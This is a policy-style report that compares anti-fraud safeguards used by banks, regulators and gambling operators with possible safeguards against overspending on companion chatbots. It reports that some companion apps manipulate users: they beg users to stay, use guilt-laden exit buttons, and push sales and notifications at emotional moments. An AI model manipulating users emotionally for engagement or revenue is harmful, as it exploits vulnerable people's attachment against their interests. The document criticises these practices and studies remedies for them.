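A bank that has convinced a customer of the fraud still has to keep them from paying the same fraudster, or a new one, a few weeks later. Some firms in the FCA review marked victims' accounts so that staff would know about the earlier fraud. One firm did weekly reviews for two months on the account of a customer who had recently divorced and was supporting a child through cancer treatment. Others checked in regularly after closing a case, referred victims to charities, or temporarily restricted accounts when they were especially worried.

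Victims may stop using the support they are offered. CREST cites research by Cross in which as many as 90% of people who attended a peer support group stopped coming within a year. Some were uncomfortable discussing private conversations. How well advice works may also depend on how it reaches victims. The City of London Police and the University of Cambridge set out to test this in a randomised trial, the College of Policing's *Fraud victim crime prevention RCT*.

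Sometimes nothing a bank does is enough to protect a customer. Under the Banking Protocol, UK banks can alert the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded, but firms told the FCA that even a police visit does not always end the fraudster's influence. One firm considered whether closing a victim's account would cause further harm, and closed it after every other attempt to intervene had failed. Closing an account, however, doesn't stop a customer from opening another elsewhere.

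Relatives may notice the fraud before the victim accepts it. In one case, a victim's father went to a local branch to report the fraud and explain why his child was vulnerable. The bank did nothing, and the fraud continued for nearly 18 months and cost the victim £121,000. Some firms were reluctant to act on such reports because the relatives had no authority over the account. The FCA says banks may still engage with relatives where there are signs of fraud or coercion, provided they follow data protection law.

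## What do payment delays, account limits and compulsory refunds achieve?

When a customer decides to pay despite a warning, the bank or the police may still be able to delay the transfer or restrict the account, and the bank may have to refund the money afterwards. In Britain, victims get back most of the money covered by the compulsory refund rules. The rules have probably also reduced fraud, because banks now lose money when they fail to prevent it. Delays and restrictions give victims time to reconsider, but there is much less evidence on how many do.

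### Delaying a transfer or calling the police

British payment firms normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold it for up to three more business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. They must also need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. The firm must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. If a chatbot encouraged a customer to spend their savings, the firm couldn't use this power to delay the payment, because nobody would be committing fraud.

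A payment hold works best against false deadlines. With a three-day hold, the woman who rushed to pay for the soldier's bags would have had time to check the story, but the fraudster could also have used those days to reassure her. When the hold ends, the firm has to make the payment or refuse it.

Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect fraud question the customer in private and can call the police, who send an officer to the branch. The scheme began in London in 2016 and covered every UK police force by 2018. The officer can explain the fraud and look for the criminal, but can't forbid an adult to make a payment. The visit also doesn't always end the fraudster's influence over the customer.

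### Restricting a victim's account

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, goes further by allowing police to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being defrauded. According to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025), police must judge the order necessary to protect someone who is likely to send money to a fraudster, or to withdraw cash or borrow for one. They consider whether the victim has already paid and is still in contact with the fraudster.

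An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can renew it five times, for about six months in total. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that police may use it only as a last resort and that victims can still withdraw money for living expenses. When parliament passed the law, a minister cited a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

Police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the fraudster. Two had reached the maximum number of renewals, and nine were still in force. The ministry does not report what the two people did once they regained control of their money, which would be some of the best evidence on whether a long restriction changes minds.

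By the end of June 2026, the total had risen to 18, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, losses to "internet love scams" fell from S$12.2m to S$8.4m, and the number of cases fell from 428 to 373. A few orders could have prevented some large losses, but they can't explain the fall in cases, since police use them only on people who are already victims.

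Singapore also has milder measures that affect many more people. Major banks impose a waiting period when a customer raises a transfer limit, and they block or hold some transactions that would drain a large balance. About 589,000 customers have chosen to lock up savings, averaging roughly S$83,000 each, with a service called Money Lock. A victim could still ask to unlock the money, but that would add a step before paying.

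### Trusted contacts and brokerage holds

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires them to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. The firm may call this person if it suspects financial exploitation or can't reach the customer. The contact has no authority over the account.

FINRA also allows a firm to hold a withdrawal or a sale of investments if the firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer. The customer must be at least 65, or have an impairment that the firm believes leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must notify the customer and the trusted contact within two business days, but it doesn't have to notify anyone it suspects of the exploitation. This exception helps in romance fraud because a customer who is already attached to a fraudster might name him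 as the trusted contact.

| Measure | Who decides | What they need | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Payment firm | Reasonable suspicion of fraud | Up to three extra business days |
| Banking Protocol | Branch staff, then police | Suspicion of fraud | No formal hold |
| Singapore restriction order | Police | A victim likely to pay a fraudster | 30 days, renewable five times |
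| US brokerage hold | Brokerage firm | Suspected exploitation of an older or impaired customer | Up to 55 business days |

The brokerage rules could protect a retired victim of romance baiting who sells shares to fund a fake investment. The brokerage firm would not place a hold for a healthy 50-year-old in the same situation, although it could still call their trusted contact.

### How the UK refund rule works

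Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of APP fraud. Seers reported for Reuters that no other country required this as of June 2026. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay from one UK account to another through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the country's main systems for instant and high-value transfers.

Suppose a customer loses £20,000. The customer's bank, called the sending firm, can deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, it refunds £19,900, normally within five business days. It then claims half of that from the receiving firm, which held the account the money went to, so each firm pays £9,950.

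The maximum compulsory refund is £85,000 per claim, so someone who lost £120,000 could be left at least £35,000 short, although some banks choose to pay more. The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which found that more than 99% of reimbursable claims were below the cap.

Customers must also pay attention to relevant warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer the firm's questions, and consent to a police report if required. A bank can refuse a refund only if the customer was grossly negligent, not just careless, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

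A firm can't apply the duty of caution or the excess to a vulnerable customer if the vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. In the £20,000 example, each firm would then pay £10,000. A recent bereavement could make a romance fraud victim vulnerable in this way, but firms apply the exception very differently. Frontier found that the share of claims in which firms identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2% to 38%.

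The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and payments by cash, card or gift card. Romance fraudsters use many of these methods, so a victim's protection depends partly on how the fraudster asked for the money.

### How refunds change what firms spend on prevention

Before the rule, many large banks followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023, they refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses, while firms outside the code refunded 17%. Receiving firms generally paid nothing. The table shows roughly what each firm would pay for every £1m customers lost, assuming that the whole loss now qualifies for a refund and ignoring the excess.

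| Firm | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm in the voluntary code | £680,000 | £500,000 |
| Sending firm outside the code | £170,000 | £500,000 |
| Receiving firm | Almost nothing | £500,000 |

If a receiving firm spent £500,000 a year on better checks and prevented £2m of fraud, it would now save £1m in refunds, twice what the checks cost. Before the rule, it would have saved almost nothing on refunds. The rule gives firms a strong reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. By contrast, a bank in the voluntary code may now lose less from each fraud against its own customers, because the receiving firm pays half.

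What firms told Frontier mostly fits these incentives. Firms outside the code more often described major new investment, while banks in the code more often said that the rule had sped up existing plans. One firm outside the code said that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection models and a system for holding risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, though the forecast may have been too pessimistic.

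Frontier estimates that the policy led the industry to spend an extra £31m to £42m a year on detecting and preventing fraud. Claims handling and other administration brought the total to between £44m and £56m. These are rough figures, scaled up from 17 firms that found it hard to separate the cost of the policy from what they would have spent anyway.

### How much money do victims get back?

The share of losses refunded depends on which losses are counted. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counts only claims that qualify under the rule, while UK Finance (2026) also includes international payments and losses by larger businesses.

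| Source | Period | Losses counted | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator | October 2024 to March 2026 | Claims that qualify for a refund | 88% (£316m) |
| Frontier Economics | January to September 2025 | APP fraud between UK accounts | 65%, up from 54% before the rule |
| UK Finance | 2025 | All APP fraud | 61% (£354.3m) |
| Business Quarter, citing UK Finance | January to June 2026 | All APP fraud | 65% (£205.7m) |

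The 88% figure is the most flattering because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and almost a third did not qualify. (By coincidence, £316m is also UK Finance's figure for all APP losses in the first half of 2026.)

Frontier found that refunds also varied between firms, from 21% to 94% of APP losses, though some of this variation comes from how firms record claims. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims because the customer had not been cautious enough, while others rejected none for that reason.

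Most of the refunded money comes from the firms rather than the criminals, as sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. A refund can save a victim from debt, but it doesn't restore the relationship or undo the distress. A survey cited by Frontier found that 85% of APP fraud victims suffered long-term effects.

### Did the refund rule reduce fraud?

The rule probably reduced some kinds of fraud, but it is unclear by how much, especially for romance fraud. After adjusting for the summer peak in losses each year, Frontier estimates that the value of APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73m a year.

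The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, says the fall was "due to the policy". Frontier concludes more cautiously that the reimbursement rule was at least partly responsible. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The power to delay payments came into force the same month, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two measures.

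The best evidence that compulsory refunds reduced fraud is that it fell most at the firms with the most to lose from paying them. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some not at all. The new incentives would produce this pattern, but firms with unusually high fraud in one period also tend to improve in the next, whatever the policy. In Frontier's interviews, several firms described making specific investments to avoid paying refunds, which makes the incentive explanation more convincing.

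UK Finance's totals show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025 and 22% in the first half of 2026, which seems to contradict the finding. The main reason is that UK Finance counts frauds when firms close the claims, while Frontier counts them when the payments were made. Investment scams can take 18 months on average to report, so many claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. This explains the rise in the first half of 2026 less convincingly, because the rule had been in force for over a year by then. Frontier's data end in September 2025, so fraud may have risen again since.

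To make its comparison fair, Frontier measured the value of only those frauds reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this undercounts romance fraud, which victims may not recognise for months or years. UK Finance represents banks, which have a financial interest in criticising the policy, but it is right about this limitation. City AM reports that romance fraud losses rose 23% in 2025, but many of those payments may have been made before the refund rule took effect in October 2024. Neither Frontier's figure nor City AM's can show whether romance fraud fell after that date.

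### Should platforms share the cost?

Banks argue that the rule makes them pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, 58% of APP cases began on online platforms and 16% through telecoms networks, but each group accounted for 33% of losses. Platforms would have owed about £68m of that period's refunds if charged by their share of losses, or about £119m if charged by their share of cases.

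The argument for making social media companies share the cost of refunds is similar to the argument for making receiving firms pay. A social media company can remove a fake profile before anyone falls in love with the person it describes, but it has less reason to spend money on doing so if others cover the losses. Computer Weekly quotes a related argument that technology companies will remain a "quieter voice" in joint work against fraud until they contribute money.

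Dividing the cost fairly among platforms would be harder than dividing it between banks. A bank transfer has one sending firm and one receiving firm, but a romance fraud may start on a dating app, continue on a messaging service and end at a cryptocurrency exchange. Several platforms may have helped the fraudster, and perhaps none of them saw the request for money.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams once the government has designated their sector. Penalties can exceed A$50m. Victims don't get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from a business that failed in its duties, and several businesses may share the cost, with no fixed split. The framework gives more companies a reason to act before the payment than the British system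 does, but victims may find it hard to prove what a platform should have noticed. The British system is simpler for victims because they don't have to show that the bank did anything wrong.

Singapore has also put duties on platforms, and in August 2026 it tightened its codes of practice for messaging services, social media and online shopping. Police say that earlier safeguards helped to reduce scams, citing a 14.1% fall in cases on the platforms with these duties. But scam cases overall fell by 14.4%, so the comparison gives no sign that the duties reduced scams. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements.

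British regulators have not yet made platforms contribute to refunds. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the Payment Systems Regulator promises a report on the platforms that fraudsters use most. It also plans to consult in December 2026 on collecting this information every year, with decisions due in May 2027.

### Does the fraud move elsewhere?

Some fraud probably shifts to other payment routes in response to the refund rule. Frontier estimates that losses to international APP fraud, which the rule excludes, rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025, after several stable years. Most of the people it interviewed thought fraudsters were changing their methods. APP fraud through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59m to £153m, but it had been growing since early 2023, before the regulator finalised the rule.

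This affects whether the policy is worth its cost. The £73m fall in fraud exceeds the firms' extra costs by £17m to £29m a year. Frontier then adds £18m for reductions in frauds that victims had not yet reported, and subtracts £39m, assuming the rule caused the whole rise in international fraud. The result is between a loss of £4m and a gain of £8m. Frontier still thinks the policy was probably worthwhile, because fraud might otherwise have grown, but nobody can measure by how much.

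Fraud that moves to other banks is harder to measure, though the FCA review included victims who had opened new accounts on a fraudster's instructions. In Singapore, police report that fraudsters increasingly collect cash, gold and luxury watches in person, which no bank transfer limit can stop. But cryptocurrency losses there fell by 43% in a year, so tighter bank controls don't always push fraud into cryptocurrency.

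### Do refunds make customers careless?

People may take more risks if they expect someone else to cover the loss, which economists call moral hazard. There is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution in the first 18 months, and the rate was lower in the two most recent quarters.

That figure is weak evidence because firms told Frontier that the caution standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. A better reason to doubt the objection is that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and people can't take risks because of a refund they've never heard of. This could change as awareness grows.

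Some people might also invent a fraud to claim a refund. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, and a few firms suspected there were more invented claims than they could prove.

Moral hazard seems especially unlikely in romance fraud. Someone who believes their partner is real isn't thinking about a fraud refund when they pay for a plane ticket. The promise of a refund might even help by making it easier for a victim to admit the truth.

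### When a bank or the police override the customer

Every delay or restriction will sometimes affect an honest payment. Frontier found more friction for cryptocurrency, international payments and potentially vulnerable customers, but little evidence of wider harm, and the use of Faster Payments kept growing. That growth doesn't show that the harm is small, because a person whose rent arrives late may keep using the system. Before the rule came in, the regulator estimated that delays and extra steps would cost consumers £6m to £25m a year, but Frontier did not measure the actual cost.

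The paternalism objection is that adults have a right to spend their own money, even foolishly. Singapore's law is the hardest to defend against this objection. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) describes the measures as intrusive. An order can restrict bank transfers, cash machines, credit and branch transactions. Ten of the first 12 people under an order had to ask the police to release money for daily expenses. The police approved every request, but a less severe order could have automatically allowed payments for ordinary bills. Banks said this would require major system changes, and the government decided not to prioritise them.

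The usual defence of blocking a payment is that a fraud victim's choice depends on a lie, so the block protects what the victim actually wants. This defence holds only if the police are right that there is a fraud, and it is much weaker for a companion chatbot user who knows the partner is software.

People can avoid much of this conflict by choosing a safeguard before they need it. Members of Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme can now name up to two people to receive copies of notifications about important transactions. A relative who sees an unusual withdrawal can ask about it, but the member still decides what to do with the money.

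## Which of these safeguards could work for companion chatbots?

The most promising safeguards to borrow are spending limits that people set in advance and can't quickly raise, and having a person ask heavy spenders about their spending and tell them the real total. Both have some support from gambling research, and gamblers, like chatbot users, know who is taking their money. No published trial seems to have tested whether any safeguard reduces spending on companion chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, finds that commercial chatbots lack effective safeguards and independent safety testing, and describes the available policy solutions as untested.

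### Who is in a position to help?

A bank sees a payment but not the conversation that led to it. It gains little from letting a fraudulent payment through, and in the UK it may have to refund half the money. A chatbot company can see both the conversation and the payment, so it could notice trouble much earlier, but it makes money when an attached user overspends.

Gambling companies have the same conflict of interest, and many handle it badly. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed 55 studies of tools meant to protect gamblers. One of those studies found that venue staff took appropriate action in only 7% of cases where a player showed signs of a problem. *Context matters*, a synthesis of qualitative research, reports complaints from venue staff that automated alarms rarely led anyone to step in.

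How much a safeguard would cost a chatbot company depends on how much of its income comes from heavy spenders. Suppose 100,000 people pay for a companion app, of whom 99,500 spend £15 a month and 500 spend £400. The heavy spenders provide £200,000 of the £1.69m monthly revenue, or about 12%. Cutting their spending by a quarter would cost the company about 3% of its revenue. If they provided half the revenue, the same cut would cost 12.5%, and the company would have a much stronger reason to resist.

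Other companies have a weaker conflict of interest, but each sees less of what a user does. An app store can add up someone's purchases across every app, though it usually takes a share of each sale. A card issuer sees only the charge. The developer of the underlying model may process a companion app's conversations without seeing any payments.

To compare the safeguards, imagine a user called Helen who pays £15 a month for a companion app. After her husband dies, she also starts buying £35 packs of in-app currency. She buys two in the first month, six in the second and 11 in the third, so her monthly bill rises to £85, then £225, then £400. Nobody has lied to her, and the companion may be a real comfort. A good safeguard would help her if she can't afford this and only slightly inconvenience her if she can.

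### Keeping sales out of the companion's voice

In romance fraud, the victim loves the person asking for money. Bank staff try to get around this by questioning customers in private, but they can't make the fraudster stop asking. A companion company, however, can stop its chatbot from selling. It can put every offer on a separate shop page, remove the companion's picture from payment screens and instruct the chatbot never to mention upgrades. If a user writes that she hasn't slept since a funeral, the companion shouldn't reply with a locked voice message that costs 200 coins.

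Banning offers from the chat altogether would be safer than banning them only at emotional moments. The narrower ban would require software that detects when people are upset, and a company could use the same software to find the best time to sell.

Model developers' published rules cover part of this. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says it won't allow anyone to use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that does the user no good.

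OpenAI also has a policy on emotional reliance. It trained ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and to encourage them to contact other people and professionals, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Later updates to the Model Spec added guidance on relationships with teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and on memory and personalisation, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

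These commitments concern how the model behaves, so they don't limit what a companion app charges or how much a user can spend. The ban on manipulation applies to every use of OpenAI's models, but the company gives outside developers broad freedom to write their own instructions. It encourages but doesn't require them to follow some further principles that it applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. Platformer points out that companies trying to reduce emotional dependence are also trying to build products that people feel they can't live without.

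A company could keep sales pitches out of the chat and still reach Helen through notifications. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues' test account dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. A ban on selling through the companion would have to cover notifications too.

### Showing the total in pounds

Small payments can add up to a large loss without anyone noticing, as they did for the romance fraud victim whose bank missed 403 of them. Companion apps make the total harder to notice by pricing things in coins. Before Helen buys her eleventh pack, the payment screen could show that she has spent £365 this month, that this pack would make it £400, and that she used to spend £15. The Center for Democracy and Technology's catalogue of chatbots' dark patterns recommends showing users how much time and money they have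 spent, according to 404 Media.

Small experiments suggest that showing gamblers information about their own spending works better than a general warning. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure* (McGivern, Hussain and colleagues, 2019), 45 casual gamblers played simulated roulette with play money, in a game rigged so that they lost overall. Messages about the player's own spending led to smaller bets than generic warnings did (p = 0.035), and generic warnings did no better than the control messages.

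General education seems to do little. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* compared players who received a video or a quiz about mistaken gambling beliefs with a control group. Each comparison included more than 10,000 people, and neither intervention changed how much they gambled.

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and found that pop-up messages of all kinds had a moderate short-term effect on gambling behaviour. The effect averaged about half a standard deviation (g = 0.505) but varied widely between studies. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which messages that asked players to think about their own gambling worked better than purely informative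 ones. Helen's payment screen could therefore show the total and ask whether it is more than she meant to spend.

The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler who sees a large loss usually got nothing in return, whereas Helen may see that she has spent £400 and decide the companion was worth it. A total would help her most if she had lost track of her spending. An app store could show her a fuller total than the app could, since it would include any other companion apps she uses, but it would miss anything she paid on the apps' websites.

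### Limits set in advance

Singapore's Money Lock lets bank customers put savings out of easy reach before a fraudster contacts them. Similarly, Helen could choose a spending limit when she joins the app, before she is attached to the companion or grieving. With a limit of £50 a month, she could pay for her subscription and one pack, and the app would block a second pack. Over the three months she would spend £150 instead of £710.

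Letting people set their own limit works only if they choose a useful one and keep it. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports on a trial with 4,328 new customers of a Finnish gambling site who mainly played online slots. The site randomly prompted some of them to set a deposit limit, either when they registered or around the time of their first deposit. Depending on the timing, 22% to 45% of those who saw the prompt set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those who weren't prompted.

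After 90 days, the prompted customers had lost about as much money as the others. This was also true of the 10% who gambled on the most days, so the result isn't just due to people who barely played. Customers could choose a limit of any size and raise or remove it after waiting seven days. About a third of those who set a limit later raised or removed it.

Helen could get around her limit in the same way, by asking for a higher one when the app refuses her second pack, waiting a week, and buying more. But her request would be a useful warning sign. In the Finnish trial, customers who raised or removed their limits lost more than those who kept them. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* found that Norwegians who chose higher limits gambled more heavily two years later. The company could ask Helen about her spending before the new limit took effect.

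*Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules in 30 European countries. It cites a Canadian study in which people who set limits they couldn't exceed cut their spending more than people who set limits they could. Germany caps deposits at €1,000 a month across all its licensed online operators, so a customer can't evade the cap by opening another account. An app store could apply Helen's limit to every companion app on her phone. A card issuer could also cover website payments, but only if it could tell which merchants were selling companions.

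A spending cap chosen by the company might be too high to matter. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 0.3% of a betting site's 47,000 customers ever exceeded the deposit limits the site had imposed. Laboratory studies cited in *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* found that reminders can help people keep to a limit they chose themselves, though the samples were small.

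Voluntary limits also help few people if the app hides them in a menu. In one study that Riley and colleagues reviewed, only 1.31% of almost 50,000 gamblers used a voluntary limit. *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool* reports that many customers avoid such tools because they think the tools are only for people with gambling problems. A companion app could avoid that impression by asking every new user how much they want to spend each month.

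Spending limits inside a chatbot app can't prevent the kind of loss in the worst documented cases. A limit on what Tom Millar paid OpenAI, for example, would not have stopped him from buying a telescope. These cases involved ChatGPT, which supports the argument in JCOTS's report against treating companion apps separately from general chatbots that people use for companionship.

### A delay before unusual spending

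A delay works best against romance fraud when the fraudster has invented a deadline. Companion apps give users less reason to hurry, except when they sell limited-time items such as outfits. A night's wait might prevent an impulsive purchase at 2 am, but it probably wouldn't change how Helen feels about her companion. Riley and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which at-risk online gamblers excluded themselves from gambling sites for seven days. The break reduced cravings but not short-term gambling.

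The delay would help Helen only if it took account of her earlier purchases. Her packs cost £35 each, so a delay on purchases over £100 would never affect her. A delay on any purchase that takes the month's total above £100 would apply to her third pack in the second month after her husband's death. It would also delay an expensive birthday present for someone's companion, but waiting a day for that does little harm compared with what a late rent payment could do.

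The app maker or the app store could apply this delay, since both can see the running total. A card issuer could decline the charge, but would find it harder to hold it overnight and then approve it. The delay could backfire if the app maker used the time to remind Helen that her companion was waiting for its gift, so the app maker would have to avoid messaging her about the purchase until the delay ended.

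### Asking questions instead of showing a warning

Bank staff had some success when they helped romance fraud victims examine the fraudster's story. Helen has no false story to examine, but someone could ask how much she thinks she spent this month, how much she meant to spend and whether she has had to cut back on anything else.

The best evidence for this approach comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of 3,009 customers from the 0.5% who had lost the most money over a year. Researchers put them into groups of three, matched by sex, age and losses, then randomly assigned one person in each group to receive a phone call, one a letter and one no contact.

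The callers told customers that they were among those who had lost the most, asked them to guess their losses for the year and offered to tell them the real figure. They were trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing. They also explained how to set limits or take a break, and helped customers who wanted to do so. The calls lasted six minutes on average.

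| Contact | Fall in losses over 12 weeks | Fall in losses over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

The 12-week figures come from *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*. For both the 12 weeks and the year, "losses" means what customers would lose on average given their bets and the odds, which removes the effect of luck. Over the year, customers who received a call lost about a quarter less than those who weren't contacted. If a call had the same effect on Helen, her monthly bill would fall from £400 to about £300, still 20 times what she used to pay.

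The true effect may be smaller, because people who answer such a call may be more willing to change than those who don't. The callers reached only 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to phone, and the 12-month results appear to cover only groups in which both the call and the letter got through. By the end of the call, the staff judged that 58% of heavy casino players were motivated to change, but only 26% of heavy lottery players. Companion chatbot users could respond differently from both. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* notes that there are few studies of calls like these.

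A private companion company would have less reason to make these calls than a state-owned operator with a duty to limit gambling harm. A trained person, or a plain screen without the companion's name or picture, would be safer than having the companion ask the questions. The company might be tempted to use the companion because Helen may trust it more than a stranger, but that would teach her to take financial advice from the product she is overspending on. The company could also pay an independent service to make the calls, with no bonuses tied to sales.

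General assistants are different because their users may be planning to spend money elsewhere and may tell no one else about it. If someone tells ChatGPT that they are quitting their job to build an app for their AI girlfriend, it could ask how long they could pay their bills if the app earned nothing. OpenAI would lose little by training its model to ask such questions, because the money would go to other people.

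### An optional trusted contact

US brokerage firms ask customers to name someone the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. OpenAI introduced something similar for ChatGPT in May 2026, but it covers the risk of self-harm, not financial harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a possible serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern but includes none of the chat.

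A version for spending could be much simpler. Helen could ask the app or the app store to message her sister if she spends more than £100 in a month. The software would need only her total spending, so nobody would have to read her conversations. Her sister could ask how she was but couldn't block a payment.

Helen may well have named her husband as her contact, and if the company never checked, its messages would still go to his phone after his death. It could ask users to confirm their contact once a year. Some people will be too ashamed of the relationship to name anyone. A controlling partner could also insist on being the contact to monitor someone's spending, so users need to be able to remove a contact privately, as they can in ChatGPT.

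Riley and colleagues describe a programme in Singapore that lets relatives apply to exclude someone from gambling. Relatives who thought it worked reported relief and better family finances. Giving relatives that power over companion apps would be hard to justify, since there is little evidence that many users suffer comparable losses, and a relative might apply simply because they disapprove of the relationship.

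### What it costs to monitor conversations

A company could notice Helen's problem without reading her chats, because it already knows that her bill has gone from £15 to £400. Reading them would reveal that her husband had died. That might help someone ask more kindly about her spending, but it wouldn't change whether they should ask.

Monitoring conversations would be more useful for someone like Dennis Biesma, who paid developers to build an app. OpenAI could see what he paid for ChatGPT, but it could have learned that he was giving up work only from his messages. To find people like him, a company would have to search private conversations for mentions of debt, job loss and grand plans.

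Many companion chatbot companies have done little to earn that kind of trust. Muldoon and Mullally cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 companion apps, in which more than 90% sold user data to third parties and one collected information about users' sexual health and prescribed medication. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", and that HiWaifu's terms were unclear about whether it shared messages with third parties. A note on Helen's account that she is recently widowed and spending more would be as useful to a sales team as to a safety team.

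Monitoring also produces false alarms, so staff who check the flags will read many private messages from people who are fine. That may be justified when someone might be suicidal, but it is much harder to justify when someone might be overspending. People who know that staff may read their messages might also stop talking about their debts, even if they have nobody else to tell.

Companies should therefore start with spending records, and analyse conversations for financial trouble only when a user has asked them to. Even then, they would need to keep the results from sales staff and delete them after dealing with the concern. This approach would miss people like Biesma unless they opted in. For users who don't opt in, a chatbot that questions a risky plan during the conversation may be a better compromise, because it doesn't need to alert anyone.

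### Letting people leave

Romance fraudsters try to stop victims from leaving, but a company can make its chatbot say goodbye when a user wants to go. This safeguard comes closest to having been tested directly. De Freitas and colleagues found that people left sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a manipulative one. They measured engagement rather than spending, but people who leave sooner have less time to see offers.

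The choice of buttons can also pressure people to keep chatting. 404 Media describes an app, Cute AI, that begs users to stay and lets them choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's break reminder as a safety measure, but it had a similar flaw. Users could choose "keep chatting" or "this was helpful", and had no button to say they were leaving. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology recommend that chatbots never use guilt or simulated distress by default when someone tries to end a conversation.

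Helen should be able to cancel in as few steps as it took to subscribe, without having to tell the companion. If she subscribed through an app store, she can already cancel in the store's settings. The company could refund her unused coins so that she doesn't stay just to spend them. It could also keep the companion's memories for several months, both in case she changes her mind and because immediate deletion might feel like another death to a recent widow.

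Cancelling a subscription might not stop a user from buying more packs of coins, so the app should offer to turn off all purchases at the same time. Some people will come back anyway. Riley and colleagues reviewed a study of online poker players in which more than two-thirds returned to gambling after first excluding themselves. If a user returns, their old spending limit should still apply.

### Support after a loss or a shutdown

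Like romance fraud victims, companion users may need help after the relationship ends, which can happen when the company changes or retires the chatbot. According to 404 Media, some attached users had mental health crises in 2023 after Replika made its chatbots less romantic. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users started building their own versions of GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it.

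People this eager to get a companion back might pay almost anyone who offers to restore it. That could be the original company, as when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users in 2025. It could also be a criminal, much as fraudsters pose as police officers who can recover a romance fraud victim's savings. A company planning to close or substantially change a companion could give users several months' notice, warn them about fake restoration services, and stop selling coins and annual subscriptions. The app store could refund unspent coins if the company had already shut down.

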